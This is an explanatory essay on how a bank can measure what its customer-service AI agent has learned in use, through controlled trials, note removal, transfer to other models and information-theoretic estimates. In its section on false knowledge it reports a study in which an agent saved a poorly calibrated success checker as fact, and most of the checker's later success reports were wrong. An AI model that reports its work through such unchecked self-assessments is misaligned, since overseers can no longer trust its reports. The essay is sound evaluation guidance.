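A bank can run its own comparison by randomly assigning each real customer to an agent with memory or to the same agent with its memory off. Assigning customers instead of conversations keeps the same person from using both versions. Any change to the model, manual or tools should reach both groups at once, because even a change to the tools can affect performance. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that adding tools, skills or helper agents can make an agent worse at tasks it had already solved, with a loss of 34.7% in the worst case, even though its weights don't change.

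Both groups need the rules that prevent serious harm, such as the ban on closing a card without consent. Staff should step in when an order fails. After two weeks, the bank checks each outcome in its records. It counts a customer who gave up or needed staff help as unresolved, and keeps them in the group it originally assigned.

Suppose the agent resolves 60% of requests without memory, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 65%. The number of customers it needs in each group is about

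n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 customers in each group. The formula assumes independent results, so the bank should count only one request per customer.

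If the memory is likely to help, the bank may not want to withhold it from half its customers. If it withholds memory from only a tenth of them, it needs about 830 conversations without memory and 7,500 with it. At 10,000 conversations a day, it could reach either total within days.

Testing a single type of request takes longer. If 40 customers a day report damaged cards, an equal split puts 20 in each group per day, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 74 days. The card rule itself should have a much larger effect. If it raises the success rate from 5% to 80%, ten customers in each group will probably be enough. The bank should set the sample sizes before the test starts, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false alarms more likely.

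An overall gain can hide opposite effects, so the bank should also sort the requests into three groups before it sees the outcomes: repeated cases, such as another damaged card; related but new cases, such as a damaged card on a joint account; and unrelated cases, such as disputed payments. A gain on repeated cases shows that the agent can reuse a lesson, and a gain on related cases shows that it can extend one. The bank should expect little gain on unrelated cases, and a loss there would suggest that the agent is applying lessons where they don't belong. If the memory starts out empty, the overall gain should begin near zero and grow from week to week.

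Each month, the bank should also rerun a fixed set of old cases in a test copy of its systems, with simulated customers. These runs must not write to the agent's memory, or the agent will learn the test cases. Running each case with and without memory shows whether a lower score comes from the stored lessons or from a change to the model or tools.

The plan ends with a planted policy change, also in the test copy. The bank reverses the card rule without telling the agent, so closing the old card first now blocks the replacement. The agent without memory follows the manual and succeeds in, say, 90% of cases. Suppose the agent with memory fails four times before it revises its rule, then succeeds in 90% of the next 16 cases. Its average success rate over the 20 requests is 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the agent without memory, so its gain is −0.18. An agent that never revised the rule would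 have a success rate close to zero.

Success rates can't show whether the agent is still following a rule that has become unnecessary, so the bank should test for that separately. It can repair the card system in the test copy, then count how many old cards the agent still closes before ordering.

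## Estimating how much a system knows beyond its training data

A gain of eight points shows that the bank's agent has learned something in use, but not how much. The whole gain might come from one rule that applies to hundreds of requests a day, or from a thousand rules that each apply once a month. The bank needs to know which before it changes supplier, because it may lose some of that knowledge in the switch.

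### What counts as an item of knowledge

An item counts as knowledge beyond the training data if it was absent from that data, the system acquired it in use, and it can change an answer or an action. The card rule meets all three conditions. No public text contains it, the agent got it from a colleague's correction, and the agent now closes the old card before ordering a new one.

Rules that are only partly new to the model are harder to count, because a yes-or-no count leaves out partial knowledge. Suppose the original model, with no notes, already closes the old card first in three attempts out of ten. If it did so in all ten attempts, the bank shouldn't count the rule at all, but at three it is partly new. The bank shouldn't count a duplicate note either, because the agent would act the same way without it.

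The card department knew the rule long before the agent acquired it, so until then the rule was only the bank's knowledge. Such knowledge is probably common, since Amazon's engineers added a material point to most of the agent's answers. If staff put the rule in the manual, it counts as the system's knowledge only if the bank treats the manual as part of the system.

An item can also meet all three conditions and be false. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled robots and saved programs and notes between tasks. One agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly, calibrated it on only 16 attempts, and saved the result in its memory as a fact. The program later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. An inventory should therefore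 list harmful lessons separately.

### Counting notes and how often the agent uses them

Anyone with access to the store can easily count the notes, but the total can be almost useless as a measure of what the system has learned. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems that built a library of reusable tools while solving mathematics problems. It found that neither system directly reused what it had stored. Their developers had relied on accuracy scores, which hid the problem. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined one of the systems more closely and concluded that its saved results were too specific to help with other problems.

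Search logs are better evidence of what a system has learned. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent that learned to use the image editor GIMP finished with 27 stored skills and fetched at least one skill in 82.4% of its runs. In 43.3% of recorded fetches, the skill came from a different task. But the logs don't record whether the agent followed the skill or whether it helped. Repeated failures on one task also led to repeated changes to the skill library, but the agent's results on that task didn't improve, so frequent edits aren't a sign of growing knowledge.

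The use of saved skills also tends to be uneven. In part of the *SEAR* study, Claude Opus 5 reused 202 saved skills a total of 660 times, an average of about three times each, but 66 later programs used the same skill for gripping a bowl by its rim. A weaker model used saved code in only 20% of its programs for the same family of tasks.

### Removing notes

The bank can find out how much the notes help by removing them. Emptying the whole store gives the same comparison as gain. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, removing one agent's long-term memory cut the share of tasks it solved within three tries from 45% to 25%, or from 18 of 40 tasks to 10. This result gives the value of the whole memory, but not of any single note.

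*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual memories, each of which recorded a visit to a web page. A language model answered each question twice with the same filler text in its context, once with the memory and once without it. When the memory contained the answer, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 46.0%, so the model still failed more than half the time with the answer in its context. Across all 1,157 pairs of a memory and a question, including many where the memory didn't contain the answer, 84.8% showed no change. The bank should therefore test each note on requests where it could matter, because a random request will usually show no effect.

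The same experiment shows how a memory store can lose knowledge while its number of entries stays the same. The researchers compared each memory's benefit on questions it could answer with its benefit on similar questions it couldn't. When the memories were stored as full text, averaging 9,228 tokens, the difference was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is a correct answer. When they were stored as summaries averaging 323 tokens, it was 0.06. The researchers tested only one way of writing summaries, and even the full memories had no measurable effect in separate tests on coding tasks. Still, anyone who condenses the entries in a store should repeat the removal tests afterwards.

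A single result for a single memory is unreliable. Moving the memory to another place in the context changed 10% of the verdicts on whether it helped, harmed or made no difference. Yang and colleagues sent 1,124 requests without the memory and repeated them a day later, and 82 results changed.

Removing notes one at a time also gives the wrong total when notes overlap or depend on each other. Suppose the card rule raises the success rate on damaged cards from 5% to 80%. If the store holds two copies of the rule, removing either one leaves the rate at 80%, so each appears to contribute nothing, although removing both lowers the rate by 75 points. If instead one note gives the rule and another gives a code that the card system requires, removing either lowers the rate by 75 points, and adding the two losses gives 150 points, twice the true value.

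The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging what each note adds over every order in which the bank could add the notes. In both examples it gives each note 37.5 points, and these add up to the correct total. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every note, and 20 notes have more than a million. In practice, the bank can instead remove all the notes on one topic together.

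### Giving the notes to another model

If a second model improves when it receives the first model's notes, at least some of the knowledge must be in the notes and not in the first model's weights. In Tablan and colleagues' transfer experiment, each of the two models improved when it received the other's notes.

The test can also show whether a poor result comes from the notes or from the model that reads them. On the hardest tasks in the *SEAR* study, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library and 42.4% with its own. It succeeded 55.7% of the time with Kimi-k3's library and 60.6% with Claude Opus 5's, so it can use a library, though a removal test alone might suggest otherwise. GPT-5.6-sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, and the model kept reusing old settings after they had failed in a new scene.

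Notes from a stronger model often help a weaker one. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-Astra wrote lessons about controlling a robot. Using them raised the model's own success rate from 46.7% to 81.7%, and weaker models also improved when given the same text. But in *MemCollab* (2026), when a model with 7 billion weights was given notes from one with 32 billion, its score on mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 42.7%. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's notes than with none, and best with their own.

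A swap can therefore understate what the original system knows. It also misses habits that the notes don't mention, such as always rereading a card number before closing the card. Still, *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memory stayed more useful when the researchers moved it to another model than to another set of questions. For the bank, a new card system might make more notes useless than a new model would.

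### New facts and secret training data

Asking about events after the training cutoff is a simple way to test a model on items that were absent from its training data. If the data ends in June and the bank changes a fee in September, the data can't include the change. The bank has to turn off document search during the test, or the agent may look up the fee.

The original model should answer the same questions, because it can guess some of them. Suppose the agent answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and the original model answers 32, perhaps because fees usually go up. The agent's normalised gain is then (70 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 38/68, or about 56%.

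Questions chosen by date miss older knowledge that was never public, such as the card rule, which may be ten years old. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts, as Padmanabhan and colleagues did. But a test with invented facts measures how well a system can learn rather than what it has already learned at work.

Developers usually keep their training data secret, so it is hard to prove that older knowledge is absent from it. Someone may have described the card rule on a forum, or an employee may have pasted it into a chatbot whose conversations the developer uses for training. Outsiders can try membership inference, which looks for signs that a text was in a model's training data. The standard version checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well.

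This test works poorly on large models. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports training hundreds of models on datasets of different sizes and finding that the test's accuracy fell towards chance as the data grew. The paper predicts that the test can't identify the average training text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. One model it mentions has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per weight.

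Getting the model to produce the rule doesn't show that the rule was in its training data either. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum, and it might similarly work out that the old card has to be closed first. The bank can instead check whether the original model follows the rule without notes. If it doesn't, the bank can treat the rule as new for practical purposes, although this doesn't prove that it is.

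### Measuring knowledge in bits

A measure in bits can give partial credit for a rule that the model could sometimes guess. If the probability of the right answer rises from p₀ to p₁, the information gained is

log₂(p₁ / p₀).

Suppose the agent used to close the old card first with probability 0.1 and now does so with probability 0.8. The probability has risen eightfold, or three doublings, so the agent has gained 3 bits. If it had started at 0.4, it would have gained only 1 bit. A harmful note that lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 would count as −3 bits.

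The bank can estimate these probabilities by running the same request many times. If the original model never closes the old card in 100 attempts, its chance of doing so is probably below 3%, so the bank can report a gain of at least log₂(0.8/0.03), or about 4.7 bits. Treating that chance as zero would give an infinite gain.

Bits don't measure how useful the knowledge is. A rise from 0.001 to 0.008 is also 3 bits, but the agent would still nearly always fail. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule's contribution to average performance is proportional to how often the rule applies. If 40 of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations concern damaged cards, a 3-bit gain on those cases averages only 0.012 bits per conversation, but it would still prevent about 28 failed orders a day.

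Prequential coding extends this idea to a whole course of learning. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. Without any prediction, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to send, for a total of about 199,000 bits. If both train the same network on the labels sent so far, Alice can use its predictions to shorten the code for the next ones, and Bob ends up with the same trained network without her sending its weights. With the best network, Alice needed 4,100 bits to send all the labels.

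Some of those 4,100 bits paid for mistakes the network made before it had learned. Blier and Ollivier estimate the information in the trained weights by subtracting the cost of the same labels under the final network:

excess = Σ log₂(1/pₜ) − Σ log₂(1/qₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the network gave to the correct label t before training on it, and qₜ is the probability the final network gives to the same label.

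The bank could apply the formula to its own records if it scores each request before the agent learns from it. Suppose the agent's probability of taking the right action on four damaged-card requests is 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. Its total log loss is 5.5 bits. If the probability had been 0.8 on all four, the total would have been 1.3 bits, so the excess is 4.2 bits. A faster learner with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 has an excess of only 3 bits, although it ends with the same ability.

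The excess therefore depends on how the system learned as well as on what it knows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate practically useful but not rigorous. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give it a more rigorous basis by proving that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the average excess is an upper limit on the length of a description of the trained weights.

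Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on new examples instead. Their measure is close to zero for random labels, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict new examples. This is sensible for general skills but can miss separate facts. An agent that learned the opening hours of 50 branches would score almost zero if the test used 50 other branches.

### Why knowledge in weights is harder to count

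Unlike notes, weights have no entries to list or delete one at a time, and one rule may depend on many weights. Restoring the original weights removes everything the model learned in training, including its tone and habits, so the result doesn't show how much any one rule contributed.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model's weights can hold by training small models on random sequences, which have no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added data, the total that each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test in a different setup, so the 3.6 figure isn't universal.

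Suppose the bank has trained an adapter with 262,144 weights. At those two rates, it could hold about 26 to 118 kilobytes. This range is very rough because both experiments trained whole models from scratch. It also estimates the adapter's capacity, not how much the agent has learned.

Their method for real text is more useful to the bank. It counts only the information that the trained model has about a text beyond what a reference model already provides. The bank can use the model from before the update as its reference. For a single answer whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8, this gives the same 3 bits.

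The bank still has to decide what to ask, and it can't find knowledge it never tests for. One option is to test a random sample of the rules in the training conversations. Suppose there are 5,000 rules and staff test 200. If the update made the model follow 60 of these that it didn't follow before, it has probably learned about 30% of all the rules, or 1,500, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,200 to 1,800. The test requests should make the model apply each rule, not just recite it.

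### Learning from aircraft and ships

Economists faced a similar problem with factories, whose experience is spread across workers, tools and routines. They measured that experience by its effect on costs, without having to list what the workers had learned. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Kenneth Arrow cites a finding from aircraft production that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type is proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of the number built therefore cuts the labour per airframe by about 21%.

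The bank could draw a similar experience curve by plotting staff time per damaged card against the number of damaged cards the agent has handled. The curve would reflect knowledge in both notes and weights, as well as improvements to the manual and staff training, so it couldn't show where the knowledge is.

Experience can also fade. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. They estimated the stock of knowledge K with

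Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ,

where q is the month's output and λ is the share of knowledge that lasts from one month to the next. Their estimate of λ was about 0.75, which would leave only 3% of the original knowledge after a year. Peter Thompson (2007) later used better data and found much slower forgetting, so the exact rate is in doubt.

The total number of lessons the bank's agent has saved overstates what it knows, because some lessons go out of date. If the agent gains 100 useful lessons a month and 10% of its stock goes out of date each month, the formula gives a limit of 100/0.1 = 1,000 useful lessons. After five years the agent will have saved 6,000 lessons, but only about 1,000 will still be useful.

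### An inventory for the bank's agent

Suppose the bank's agent handles 10,000 requests a day with a store of notes and a trained adapter. An inventory might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Result | How the bank gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the store | 5,000 | Count them |
| Distinct lessons | 4,100 | Merge duplicates |
| Lessons new to the model | 3,200 | Test the original model without notes |
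| New lessons retrieved in the past 90 days | 1,100 | Read the search logs |
| Lessons that help | 380 | Remove each one and rerun related requests |
| Lessons that do harm | 40 | Use the same removal test |
| Requests lost per day without the store | 600 | Run the agent with an empty store |
| Requests lost per day without the adapter | 100 | Run the agent with its original weights |
| Requests gained per day when a new model uses the store | 400 | Run the new model with and without the store |

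The bank could truthfully advertise an agent that has learned 5,000 lessons, but only 380 have a measurable benefit. Of the 1,100 lessons in recent use, 680 showed no clear effect, because some overlap with other lessons and others have effects too small to detect. Running ten simulated conversations with each lesson and ten without it requires 22,000 conversations, and even then the bank will detect only large effects. The 2,100 new lessons that nobody needed in the past 90 days may include valuable ones about rare events, such as a wave of fraud, so the bank should test a sample of those too.

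Emptying the store lowers the success rate from 68% to 62%, or 600 requests a day. The new model resolves 71% with the store and 67% without it, a gain of 400 requests a day, so on this measure the store keeps two thirds of its value. The smaller gain doesn't show how many lessons stopped working, because the new model also handles more requests without help. Suppose the bank retests the 380 helpful lessons and finds that 330 still help, the new model doesn't need 30, and it misapplies 20. Only the 20 misapplied lessons are a real loss. The adapter fits only the old model, so the bank would have to train a new one to recover any of its benefit that the new model lacks.

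A company that runs its own agent could obtain all these figures today if it keeps search logs and can switch the memory off. A company that rents an agent needs its vendor to supply a copy of the notes, the logs and a version without memory. An outside auditor with the same access could repeat the tests, and should choose the test requests without showing them to the vendor in advance. An auditor who can only talk to the agent as a customer could check whether it follows a particular rule, but not whether it learned the rule from use.

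The number of new lessons is the hardest figure to verify. The model's developer could search the training data for the card rule, but might miss a version worded differently. Everyone else has to rely on tests of the original model. The bank should run those tests and save the results before its supplier withdraws that model, because they can't be run afterward.
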